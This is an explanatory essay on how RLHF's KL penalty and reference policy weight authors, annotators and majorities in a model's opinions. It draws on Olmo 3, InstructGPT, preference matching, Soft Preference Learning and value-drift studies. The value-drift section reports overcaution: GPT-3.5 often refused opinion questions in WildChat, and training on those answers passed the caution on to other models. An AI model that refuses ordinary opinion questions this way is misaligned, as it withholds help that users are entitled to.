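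This result matters for any developer who uses an already fine-tuned model as the reference, because the penalty then preserves the tilt from fine-tuning as well as the influence of the original text. But comparing base models with finished ones can't show whether the shift came from the example answers, which shape the reference, or from the annotators' preference comparisons, which push the model away from it. The annotators' backgrounds don't identify the source either. InstructGPT's contractors were highly educated, but few of those who answered the survey were American, so American political categories may describe them poorly. The researchers' instructions could also have contributed just as much.

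### Olmo 3: filters and model-written answers

Ai2 has published the data and code for every stage of Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens for the main pretraining stage, about twenty times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Web pages from Common Crawl supply 76.1% of them, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%.

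Ai2 started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept about one in eighty. It used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, very short or long pages, and pages that weren't in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion, and the final mix included 3.15 billion.

If a thousand websites carry the same press release, a network trained on all of them learns from it a thousand times. Ai2 kept only one copy, so nobody gains influence by repeating a text word for word, though people who write many different texts still do.

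Ai2 then put some repetition back. It trained a classifier to score pages for quality, using ordinary web pages as negative examples. The positive examples came from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum, and from three collections in which chatbots wrote much of the text. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the training data omits the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times. A web page from 2012 can therefore appear more often in the training data because it resembles the answers that people now get from chatbots.

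Ai2 also chose how much of the training data to devote to each topic. It trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and used the results to predict which mixture would score best on a set of benchmarks. The chosen mixture contains far more science, technology and software than the web does. That is a sensible way to build a model that can program, but the benchmarks weren't designed to reflect how common different opinions are.

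After this stage, Ai2 trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, about 57% of them from sources Ai2 labels synthetic. These sources include math problems, worked examples of reasoning, and questions and answers based on Reddit and Wikipedia pages.

Models had an even larger role in supervised fine-tuning. For Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, Ai2 used about 2.3 million example answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote most of the answers to math, coding and instruction-following prompts. DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers to safety prompts and to general chat prompts, many of which came from real users.

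Ai2 evidently expected these models' views to carry over to its own model, since it removed examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values and examples that mentioned other developers. On a question like the one about cursive, the reference odds may depend more on what DeepSeek R1 happened to answer than on anything teachers or parents wrote.

Next came DPO, in which the SFT model normally serves as the reference. Ai2 built the comparisons for this stage without human votes. For each of 200,000 prompts, it took an answer from Qwen3 32B, another Alibaba model, as the preferred one and an answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected one. Ai2 wanted to teach better reasoning, and a large gap in ability between the two models helps with that. But if the two disagree on a matter of opinion, the larger model's answer is still labeled as preferred. Ai2 dropped the KL penalty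 from the final stage of reinforcement learning, so the reference directly affects this model only through DPO.

### Two electorates

The people who wrote the pretraining text determine much of the reference in preference training, and the annotators determine the reward. Writers have more influence the more they write, and annotators have more influence the more comparisons they make.

InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI divided the loss by the number of pairs, so each ranked prompt had the same weight. But a contractor who ranked twice as many prompts still had twice the influence, and for most prompts a single contractor made all the comparisons.

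It seems to have mattered little which contractors OpenAI used from this pool. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in their own training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. But all five groups had passed the same screening, so the result is weak evidence of how well the contractors represent anyone else.

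*Equal weighting* counts each person once. *Volume weighting* counts each text or comparison once, so prolific people count for more. The difference can be very large. Suppose 1,000 people have a view on cursive:

- 100 people want schools to teach it, and they write 2,700 posts, or 27 each.
- 900 people want schools to drop it, and they write 300 posts, or one for every three people.

A network that learns the frequencies in these 3,000 posts answers yes 90% of the time, although only 10% of the people hold that view. Suppose developers use this network as the reference and give each of the 1,000 people one vote. The vote is 90% for no, which at β = 1 is just enough to bring the model down to answering yes half the time. If the reference had weighted each person equally, it would have started at 10% yes, and the same vote would have reduced that to 1.2%.

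The general rule follows from the formula for two answers. Here n is the number of people on each side, and v is the average number of posts each of them writes.

1. The reference odds of the rival are [n(rival)/n(established)] · [v(rival)/v(established)].
2. If everyone votes once, the odds of the vote are n(rival)/n(established), which the formula raises to the power 1/β.
3. Multiplying the two gives π*(rival)/π*(established) = [v(rival)/v(established)] · [n(rival)/n(established)]^(1 + 1/β).

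If opponents of the established answer outnumber its supporters nine to one, the supporters can still keep that answer at half of the model's output at β = 1 by writing 81 times as much per person. This is the ratio in the example, where supporters write 27 posts each and opponents write a third of a post each. At β = 0.5 the supporters would have to write 729 times as much per person, and at β = 0.1 about 31 billion times as much.

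A small β therefore removes most of prolific authors' advantage when the vote is lopsided, but not when it is close. If 52% of people prefer the rival answer, the other 48% can still have their preferred answer make up half of the output at β = 0.1 by writing only 2.4 times as much per person as the majority.

Uneven participation can also distort the vote. If the developers collect comparisons from volunteers, and the same 100 people supply 90% of the comparisons, the recorded vote is 90% in favor of yes. At β = 1 the model then answers no only 1.2% of the time, although 900 of the 1,000 people prefer no.

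Developers limit how much text comes from one contributor or follows one pattern when they can identify the contributor or recognize the pattern. OpenAI accepted at most 200 prompts from each customer account. Ai2 found 1,284 appearances of Natsuki, 1,243 of Monika, 1,076 of Sayori and 957 of Yuri in a set of 57,819 chat prompts it was preparing for reinforcement learning. All four are characters in the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, and a small number of devoted users may well have written most of these prompts. Ai2 kept at most ten appearances of each character. Web pages seldom identify their authors reliably enough for developers to apply a similar limit.

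Removing copies helps only when people post the same text more than once. If each of the 100 supporters of cursive had posted one text 27 times, removing the copies would leave 100 posts in favor and 300 against, and the reference would output "yes" 25% of the time. If each had written 27 different posts, the reference would still output "yes" 90% of the time.

Equal weighting doesn't settle how the model should divide its answers among groups. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that each group's favorite answer should get a share of the output that is at least some fraction of the group's share of the population. Reward-based training without a KL penalty fails this test because even a bare majority's favorite gets all of the output. With two answers and a reference policy that splits evenly between them, a KL penalty at β = 1 meets the standard perfectly,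 since each answer's share of the output equals its share of the vote.

Choosing β therefore involves a trade-off that the worked example doesn't show. Lowering β reduces the influence of prolific authors but also excludes the preferences of annotators in the minority. Raising it does the opposite. A reference that gives equal probability to each answer would avoid the problem for a question with two answers, but for open-ended text, a uniform reference would produce almost nothing but gibberish.

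Kim and colleagues try to meet their standard by estimating the sizes of the groups from pairwise comparisons. With three or more answers, these sizes can't always be determined exactly, because different populations can produce the same result on every pair. Their standard also covers only the evaluators, but a group that wanted more influence over a model could write more posts as well as cast more votes.

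### How far the reference is "the past"

The reference policy's training text comes from different times, so describing the policy as the past is only partly accurate. For Olmo 3, collection ended in March 2023 for Wikipedia pages, September 2024 for math pages and December 2024 for general web pages, but a page crawled in 2024 may be twenty years old. When Ai2 found near-identical pages, it kept the one with the latest crawl date.

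A corpus also accumulates text over many years, so it can lag behind a change of opinion. Suppose 90% of articles about cursive favored it for fifteen years, and only 30% did in the next five years, up to the present. If writers produced the same number of articles every year, 75% of all the articles would favor cursive. If they produced twice as many per year in the last five years, 66% would. Either way, the reference would favor an answer that most current writers reject.

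Other parts of a reference are newer than its web text. DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, after Olmo 3's last web page, so the example answers R1 generated are more recent than anything in the main corpus. The quality classifier and the topic weights also reflect what developers wanted in 2025. A penalty that keeps a model close to such a reference helps preserve these recent decisions along with older habits of writing.

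Even the old text is an unreliable guide to what people believed. People write to sell things, to argue and to entertain, and they may quote an opinion to attack it. Many beliefs are too obvious or too private to publish. For PDFs, Ai2's filters widen the gap between the text and what people believed. Its crawler didn't go behind paywalls, and Ai2 discarded documents containing personal information unless they were of a type meant for the public.

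This weakens one defense of the default, that it preserves the considered judgment of earlier generations. The defense works better for grammar, where common usage largely settles what is correct, than for a policy question such as whether to teach cursive. If each of the 300 posts against cursive had a different author, 600 of the 900 opponents wrote nothing. Their views would not affect the reference, and could affect the model only if its developers asked them to vote.

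## Two experiments on whether the reference or the majority takes over

Suppose the developers do ask everyone about cursive, and the reward model learns the result of the vote perfectly. Two groups of researchers have argued that the fine-tuned model will still misrepresent the voters, but they disagree about which answers will get too much weight. The group that proposed a training method called *preference matching* in 2024 argues that it will be the answers the reference policy already favored. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, argue that it will be the majority's answers. Each group designed a replacement for the KL penalty and tested it on small open models. Both conclusions follow from the same formula at different values of β.

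### Preference matching and preference collapse

A policy matches preferences, in the 2024 group's definition, if it gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), summed over all answers y′.

With two answers and Bradley–Terry rewards, a preference-matching model gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the vote. If 70% of voters say that schools should drop cursive, the model gives that answer 70% of the time. The researchers recommend preference matching only for questions that depend on opinion and have no single correct answer.

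They prove that if developers know the true distribution of comparisons, fitting the Bradley–Terry model recovers the true rewards. The bias enters later, when training combines those rewards with the reference. Their formula for two answers is the earlier one at β = 1, written as a share of the output instead of a ratio. With the 90–10 reference, a rival that wins 70% of the vote gets 20.6% of the output. Its share of the output equals its share of the vote only when the reference splits evenly between the two answers.

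Changing the measure of distance doesn't remove the bias. KL divergence belongs to a family called *f-divergences*, each of which averages a convex function of the ratio π/π_ref. The preference-matching researchers note that the reference probability remains a multiplier in the optimum throughout the family. For example, if developers penalized the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the optimum would be π(y) = π_ref(y) · β/(λ − r(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the cursive vote, the rival would get 26.5% at β = 1 and 89.5% at β = 0.1, compared with 20.6% and 99.8% under the usual penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues also conclude that the direction of the divergence matters less than the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities.

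If the reference is extremely one-sided, the votes hardly matter at β = 1. With a 99–1 reference, a rival with 70% of the vote gets 2.3% of the output. The researchers call this extreme case *preference collapse* and describe it as a model virtually disregarding minority preferences. But the formula favors whatever the reference favors, so it can also suppress the choice of a large majority, as it does here.

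The term "preference collapse" has since become ambiguous. In an appendix, the same researchers apply it to an evenly split reference at β = 0.1, where any answer with more than 70% of the vote gets over 99% of the output. Raheja and Pochhi use it for training with no KL penalty, which puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. A report of preference collapse may therefore mean that the model favors the reference's answer over the one most voters prefer, or that it rarely or never gives the answers preferred by a minority.

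### How one-sided is a real reference policy?

The researchers tested how often the extreme case arises. For each prompt in a dataset, they generated two answers and calculated the first answer's share of their combined probability under the reference policy. Most of these shares were close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more moderate. The researchers took this as evidence that preference collapse happens in practice.

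However, these shares compare single strings, so we can infer little from them about the reference's odds of expressing a given opinion. The researchers suspect that differences in length explain part of the result.

Equal lengths wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a model writes two 100-token answers that express the same opinion, and the log-probability of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of about 14. In roughly three quarters of such pairs, one answer has more than 99% of the combined probability, although this reflects no preference between opinions. To measure the reference's odds of saying yes on cursive, the researchers would have had to sample many answers to the same prompt and count how many said yes.

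### Taking the reference out

The preference-matching researchers looked for a bonus B that depends only on an answer's probability and makes the vote shares optimal when training maximizes Σ π(y) · [r(y) + B(π(y))].

1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) + B(π) + π·B′(π) has the same value for every answer.
2. A preference-matching policy satisfies r(y) = ln π(y) + constant. Substituting this gives B(π) + π·B′(π) = −ln π + constant.
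3. The left side is the derivative of π·B(π). Integrating both sides gives π·B(π) = −π·ln π + C₁·π + C₂.
4. Divide by π to get B(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π. The last two terms add the same total to the objective for every policy, so training can ignore them.

The remaining term is the average of −ln π, which is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its answers are. Preference matching therefore means maximizing reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. This is equivalent to maximizing reward with a KL penalty at β = 1 toward a reference that gives every possible string equal probability.

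That objective works for a short list of answers but fails for open-ended text. The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. For OPT-1.3B, an open Meta model with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity was about 2,343 without the reference and about 7 with the ordinary KL penalty. The gap was smaller for the larger Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 without the reference and 5.48 with the penalty, but one published sample consists almost entirely of the word "thank".

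The failure occurs because there are so many possible strings. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Suppose every nonsense string had a reward 20 points lower than a sensible answer's. Each would have only two billionths of that answer's weight, but together they would outweigh it by a factor of about 10³⁸.

The working version, *conditional preference matching*, uses the reference again, and counts an answer as admissible if its reference probability is at least some cutoff. Training applies the entropy bonus to admissible answers and the ordinary KL penalty to the rest. At the optimum, an admissible answer has weight exp(r(y)) and any other has weight π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)).

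The researchers tried cutoffs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In the cursive example, where each answer can be a single token, the rival barely qualifies at a cutoff of 0.1 and gets the full 70%. At 0.3, only the established answer qualifies. The weights are then 0.3 for yes and 0.1 × 0.7 for no, so the rival gets 18.9%, even less than under the ordinary penalty. The cutoff removes the reference's influence among answers that were already common, but puts a rare answer at a greater disadvantage.

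A hundred-token answer rarely has a probability as high as 0.1 under any model, so the cutoffs in the experiments presumably applied to individual tokens. The researchers' theorem covers whole answers, so it doesn't guarantee preference matching when the cutoffs apply to tokens.

### The tests on Llama and OPT

The researchers used a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. They used a fifth of the data for SFT and two fifths each for the reward model and reinforcement learning. To score a trained model, they generated two answers to each test prompt and compared how the trained model and the reward model divided probability between the two answers. The average KL divergence between these two distributions is the *preference-matching divergence*, which is zero for a perfect match.

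| Model | β | Ordinary KL penalty | Best conditional version | Its cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 0.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

The conditional version reduced the divergence in every setting, by 30% for Llama at β = 1 and by 41% for OPT at β = 0.1. But the score again compares single strings, and Llama's answers at β = 1 averaged 254 tokens under the conditional version and 108 under the old one, so length may account for some of the difference.

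The result for OPT at β = 0.1 is further complicated because the researchers divided the rewards by β before using them as the target. A 70% vote then becomes a target of 99.98%, so a model that matches the target perfectly almost never gives the answer the other 30% preferred. The researchers justify the division by saying that learned rewards are imperfect and that β may help calibrate them. That may be true, but a low score then indicates agreement with the rescaled rewards, which may not resemble the votes.

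The method also didn't make Llama's output more varied; at β = 1, its entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The researchers suggest that the model may have concentrated on answers above the cutoff. They didn't compare any model's answers with the opinions of a known population, so the experiment can't show whether voters were better represented.

### How a small β amplifies a majority

Slocum and colleagues put the values of β that developers normally use at 0.01 to 0.1. The optimal policy raises the odds of the vote to the power 1/β. Suppose the reference is evenly split between two answers and 80% of people prefer one of them. At β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the majority's answer makes up 99.9999% of the output.

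Narrow majorities also gain a lot. A 55% vote produces 88% of the output at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05. *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, gives 0.05 as the fixed value of β in open-instruct, Ai2's training code. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a 52% vote produces 98% of the output.

Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the rewards reproduce these shares and the reference gives the four options equal probability, a model trained at β = 0.1 recommends the minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

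They argue that the same mechanism affects choices nobody feels strongly about. If slightly more people prefer one of two synonyms, the model will use it almost every time. The mechanism can also make a model worse at solving problems. In their geometry example, 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. At β = 0.1, with a reference that gives both methods equal probability, the model would try coordinates only about once in 59 attempts, which would hurt it on problems that require them.

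Developers seldom consider this when they choose β. The RLHF Book lecture describes how the first RLHF project on language models set a target for the divergence from the reference and let a controller adjust β during training. The controller raised β when the model had moved too far from the reference and lowered it when the model had stayed too close. This procedure didn't require anyone to decide how much influence a 55% majority should have.

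### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues' remedy depends on an identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states as a lemma:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy. H(π, π_ref) is the *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln π_ref over the policy's answers, which is high when the policy gives answers that are improbable under the reference. The KL penalty therefore rewards variety and penalizes departures from the reference, and β sets the strength of both effects.

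*Soft Preference Learning* gives each of these effects its own weight. Training maximizes

(expected reward under π) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref),

and ordinary RLHF is the special case in which α = β. The earlier derivation of the optimum, with a division by α in place of β, gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

With two answers, reference odds R and a vote share of p for the rival, this becomes

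π*(rival)/π*(established) = R^(−β/α) · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/α).

In the cursive vote, α = 1 and β = 0.1 give the rival odds of 9^(−0.1) × 7/3, or 1.87. Its share is therefore 65.2%, close to its 70% of the vote.

In this formula, the rival reaches half of the output when p/(1 − p) = R^β, so the majority it needs depends only on β and the reference odds R. The entropy weight α determines how steeply the output changes as the vote moves away from that point. Ordinary training uses a single number for both weights, so a developer who lowers β to weaken the default also amplifies the majority.

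Here is the rival's share of the output for different votes, with the 90–10 reference throughout:

| Voters who prefer the rival | α = β = 1 | α = β = 0.278 | α = β = 0.1 | α = 1, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.002% | 25.6% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 44.5% |
| 70% | 20.6% | 70.0% | 99.8% | 65.2% |
| 90% | 50.0% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 87.8% |

The reference dominates at β = 1, as the preference-matching researchers argue, and the majority dominates at β = 0.1, as Slocum and colleagues argue. Setting β to 0.278 happens to reproduce a 70% vote exactly, but a rival with 30% of the vote then gets almost nothing and one with 90% gets almost everything. No single coefficient makes the output proportional to the vote in every case unless the reference is evenly split. With separate weights α and β, the output can be proportional if α is 1 and β is zero, and nearly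 so if β is small.

The last column assumes that each opinion is a single answer, which matters more here than under the ordinary penalty. When α = β, the reference probability has an exponent of 1, so the probabilities of different wordings add up. When β/α is 0.1, the exponent flattens the differences between strings, and an opinion gains from having many wordings. Suppose the voters stay the same, but the reference divides its 90% for yes equally among nine wordings and has only one wording for no. All ten strings then have the same reference probability, so yes outnumbers no nine to one, and the rival's share drops from 65.2% back to 20.6%. With the same voters, if yes had one wording and no had a thousand equally likely ones, the rival would get 99.9%.

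### The Mistral experiments

Slocum and colleagues also derived a version of their method that trains directly on comparisons, as DPO does. They tested it on models from the Mistral-7B family, with β fixed at 0.1.

Soft Preference Learning's optimum is the ordinary DPO optimum raised to the power β/α, so the ratio α/β works like a *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Developers usually apply temperature to each token separately, which lets errors accumulate in long answers. If a higher temperature creates a 1% chance of a bizarre token at each step, 87% of 200-token answers will contain at least one. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole answers and leaves their order unchanged.

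When writing two-sentence stories about a doctor, a DPO model sampled at a token temperature of 1.4 could degenerate into fragments of computer code, while a model trained with Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2 wrote similarly varied stories with far fewer errors. In a larger test, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and paired three measures of quality with three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine pairs, and beat every alternative way of sampling from the DPO model on six of them.

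They then gave models up to 128 attempts at math problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions, and the more difficult MATH dataset:

| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.43% | 1.24% | 1.24% | 0.91% |
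| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.75% | 54.07% | 58.34% | 43.07% |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.30% | 80.17% | 81.14% | 74.40% |
| GSM8K, easy | 1 | 34.18% | 26.40% | 24.33% | 21.86% |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 27.99% | 30.62% | 29.16% | 31.91% |
| MATH, medium | 128 | 69.07% | 62.66% | 62.01% | 66.96% |

Extra variety helped when the model made many attempts at hard problems and hurt almost everywhere else. Slocum and colleagues explain this with the formula for the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With 128 attempts, raising p from 0.5% to 1% increases the chance of solving a problem from 47% to 72%. Lowering p from 10% to 5% on an easier problem reduces that chance by about a tenth of a percentage point. A method that trades success on easy problems for success on hard ones therefore looks better as the number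 of attempts grows.

The gains also depend on the α/β ratio and the sampling rule. On hard GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning led DPO by almost ten points when α/β was 1.1 but trailed it by almost six when α/β was 1.2. When both methods used a sampling rule that discards very unlikely tokens, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems. Each dataset contributed only 200 problems, and the hard ones were a subset of these.

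DPO had made the model overconfident on multiple-choice tests, meaning that it gave its answers higher probabilities than the share it got right. Values of α/β slightly above 1 reduced this overconfidence and improved accuracy.

To compare political opinions, the researchers collected 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire, and had another model rate how strongly each response agreed with the statement. Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2 gave more varied opinions than DPO and was more coherent than DPO at a high token temperature. The more varied opinions weren't necessarily more representative, because a model could vary widely between positions that few people hold. The researchers didn't compare the spread of opinions with that of any population.

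The best settings were also far from proportional representation, which requires α = 1, or a ratio of 10 when β is 0.1. At that β, the ratios of 1.1, 1.2 and 2 correspond to an α of 0.11, 0.12 and 0.2, which would give the rival 99.7%, 99.5% and 95.8% of the output in the cursive vote. At a ratio of 11 in their chat experiments, the researchers found that answers remained mostly intelligible but quality declined, and they recommend a middle ground.

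### When disagreement is error

Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may explain part of this decline. In the comparisons used for the chat experiments, two raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of this disagreement may be random error. Amplifying the majority would then be useful, because it cancels the errors as a majority vote does.

Suppose all raters share the same standards, but each independently picks the worse answer by mistake with probability e. Two raters then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which equals 37% when e is about 24.5%. At that error rate, a model that matched the recorded votes would give the worse answer almost a quarter of the time, even though no rater wanted it. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the model would almost never give the worse answer.

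If the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion, the same training leaves a minority of 24.5% with almost no representation in the policy's outputs. The recorded votes are the same whether raters disagree or make random errors. Asking the same people the same questions again could help developers distinguish the two, since raters making random errors will contradict themselves more often than people who disagree on principle. Developers could also correct for errors before the reward reaches the policy. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss function for preference data in which some labels are reversed.

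How much training should amplify the majority's preference also depends on the question. If 70% of raters prefer the correct answer to a sum, nobody benefits from a model that gets it wrong 30% of the time. The preference-matching researchers exclude questions with a correct answer from their ideal, but each experiment's training objective uses the same weights for arithmetic and politics.

### Whether the penalty causes or prevents collapse

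*Mode collapse* is when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for it, whereas *When Human Preferences Flip* describes the penalty as a way of preventing it. Experiments support the second view in one respect, since a stronger penalty produces more varied text. *SuperHF* (2023) reports that a LLaMA model trained with no penalty reached the highest rewards but wrote almost identical answers. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, its answers were nearly as varied as the base model's and its reward was only slightly lower. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.075 increased variety more than raising the sampling temperature during training did.

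*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the goal of maximizing expected reward pushes a policy toward a single answer, and that the KL term opposes this pressure but needs careful tuning to do so. If this is right, Slocum and colleagues' complaint is better directed at a small β, which leaves the entropy term too weak.

The 2026 paper removes the pressure by dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. The model then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and a KL penalty shifts this mixture toward the reference. This method suits rewards with a natural zero, such as points in a game. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, so adding ten to all of them would make the model produce every outcome almost equally often, even though the predicted votes would stay the same.

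Whether a model has collapsed also depends on the definition. Under the definition in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, a model avoids collapse if every answer keeps some probability, so the model that gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time hasn't collapsed.

A larger β restores variety, but that variety comes from the reference policy. In the cursive vote, raising β from 0.1 to 1 makes the output more mixed but also makes the minority's answer the most likely again. Besides the problem of ties, GX-Chen and colleagues point out that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability when β is low. They note that an entropy bonus has the same effect, and so does Soft Preference Learning when α is small.

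Their own method, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), changes the rewards but not the penalty. It identifies the answers that count as good, chooses as an anchor one that is probable under the reference, and raises the rewards of the rarer ones until all the good answers are equally likely at the optimum. For two answers with equal rewards, the bonus exactly offsets the anchor's higher probability under the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues report greater variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Equal shares are a sensible target for a problem with several correct solutions, but in a vote they would be another distortion. If both answers about cursive counted as good, each would get half of the output whether the vote was 70–30 or 55–45.

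## Value drift experiments: how far preference training moves a model's opinions

The formula for the optimal policy assumes that training runs to completion on votes about the question at hand. In practice, training may stop early, and developers' comparisons may contain few votes on matters of opinion. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of several small models through SFT and then preference training. They concluded that SFT largely sets a model's opinions and that preference training on popular datasets rarely changes them much. The KL penalty could explain this, but so could comparisons in which both answers take the same side.

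### Measuring drift

The researchers started with PRISM, a set of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. They selected 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered all 550 questions five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers averaged GPT-4o's probability for each label, so a model's position on immigration might be 0.3 support, 0.6 neutral and 0.1 oppose.

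*Drift magnitude* is the change in one of these numbers between the start and the end of a training stage. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before the number comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers. But the labels are fairly coarse. "Neutral" covers both a refusal to answer and a balanced account of the arguments, which most users would see as quite different.

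### SFT and the habits of deployed models

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with three to eight billion parameters, on two public datasets. *WildChat* contains conversations between people and GPT-3.5. *Alpaca* contains instructions and answers that another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated from 175 human-written examples. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

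Training on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's neutral share on immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but increased support by 0.15. In each case, the model moved mainly toward the dataset's majority stance. GPT-4o labeled 72.3% of the relevant WildChat conversations neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples supportive.

Dataset size doesn't explain the contrast, even though WildChat is more than five times as large as Alpaca. The WildChat-trained model's drift time for the neutral share was 0.09, or about 540 of some 6,000 training steps. By then it had processed about 70,000 conversations, half as many examples as the Alpaca-trained model processed in its whole run.

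Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat made models neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to refuse questions like these. They classified 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, since they didn't train a model on WildChat with the refusals removed.

If this explanation is right, GPT-3.5's refusals made caution the default for a different model, because they shaped the SFT model that then served as the reference policy for preference training. WildChat's users chose only the questions, not GPT-3.5's answers. Alpaca's supportive answers also came from an OpenAI model, so the contrast between the two datasets largely reflects how two OpenAI models tend to respond.

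### Preference training on ordinary comparisons

The researchers next trained the SFT models with three methods: PPO with a KL penalty, DPO, and SimPO (simple preference optimization), which learns from pairs of answers as DPO does but has no reference policy. On UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 comparisons, the stances changed as follows:

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
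| Abortion | support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action | neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these drifts minimal. That seems fair for abortion, but support for climate action rose by 0.27, which isn't trivial compared with the 0.38 shift that SFT produced on immigration.

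Support rose most under SimPO on all three topics, as we would expect if a reference policy limits how far training moves a model's opinions. DPO changed more answers than its support figures alone show, because some neutral answers turned into support and others into opposition. On immigration, the share of neutral answers fell slightly more under DPO than under PPO, and on abortion it fell more under DPO than under SimPO.

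The methods differ in more than their use of a reference policy. PPO, run with a β of 0.05, has the model write new answers for a reward model to score. DPO, run with a β of 0.1, learns from fixed pairs of answers. DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 20 times as high as in the other two methods. SimPO judges an answer by its average log-probability per token, and its training signal fades once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. Any of these differences could affect how far a model's opinions move.

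A bigger problem for measuring the penalty's effect is that the comparisons contained little disagreement about values. In most pairs from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the two public datasets used, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues call this a low *value gap*. Such data effectively favor neither stance, which leaves the reference odds unchanged at every value of β, so stable opinions after training on them can't show how strongly the penalty holds those opinions in place.

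Still, the neutral share fell in all nine cases. UltraFeedback rates answers partly on helpfulness, and refusals are seldom helpful, so preference training may have removed some of the refusals that the model had learned from GPT-3.5. If so, the comparisons did favor answering over refusing, though they hardly favored one side of an issue over another.

### Comparisons with a wide value gap

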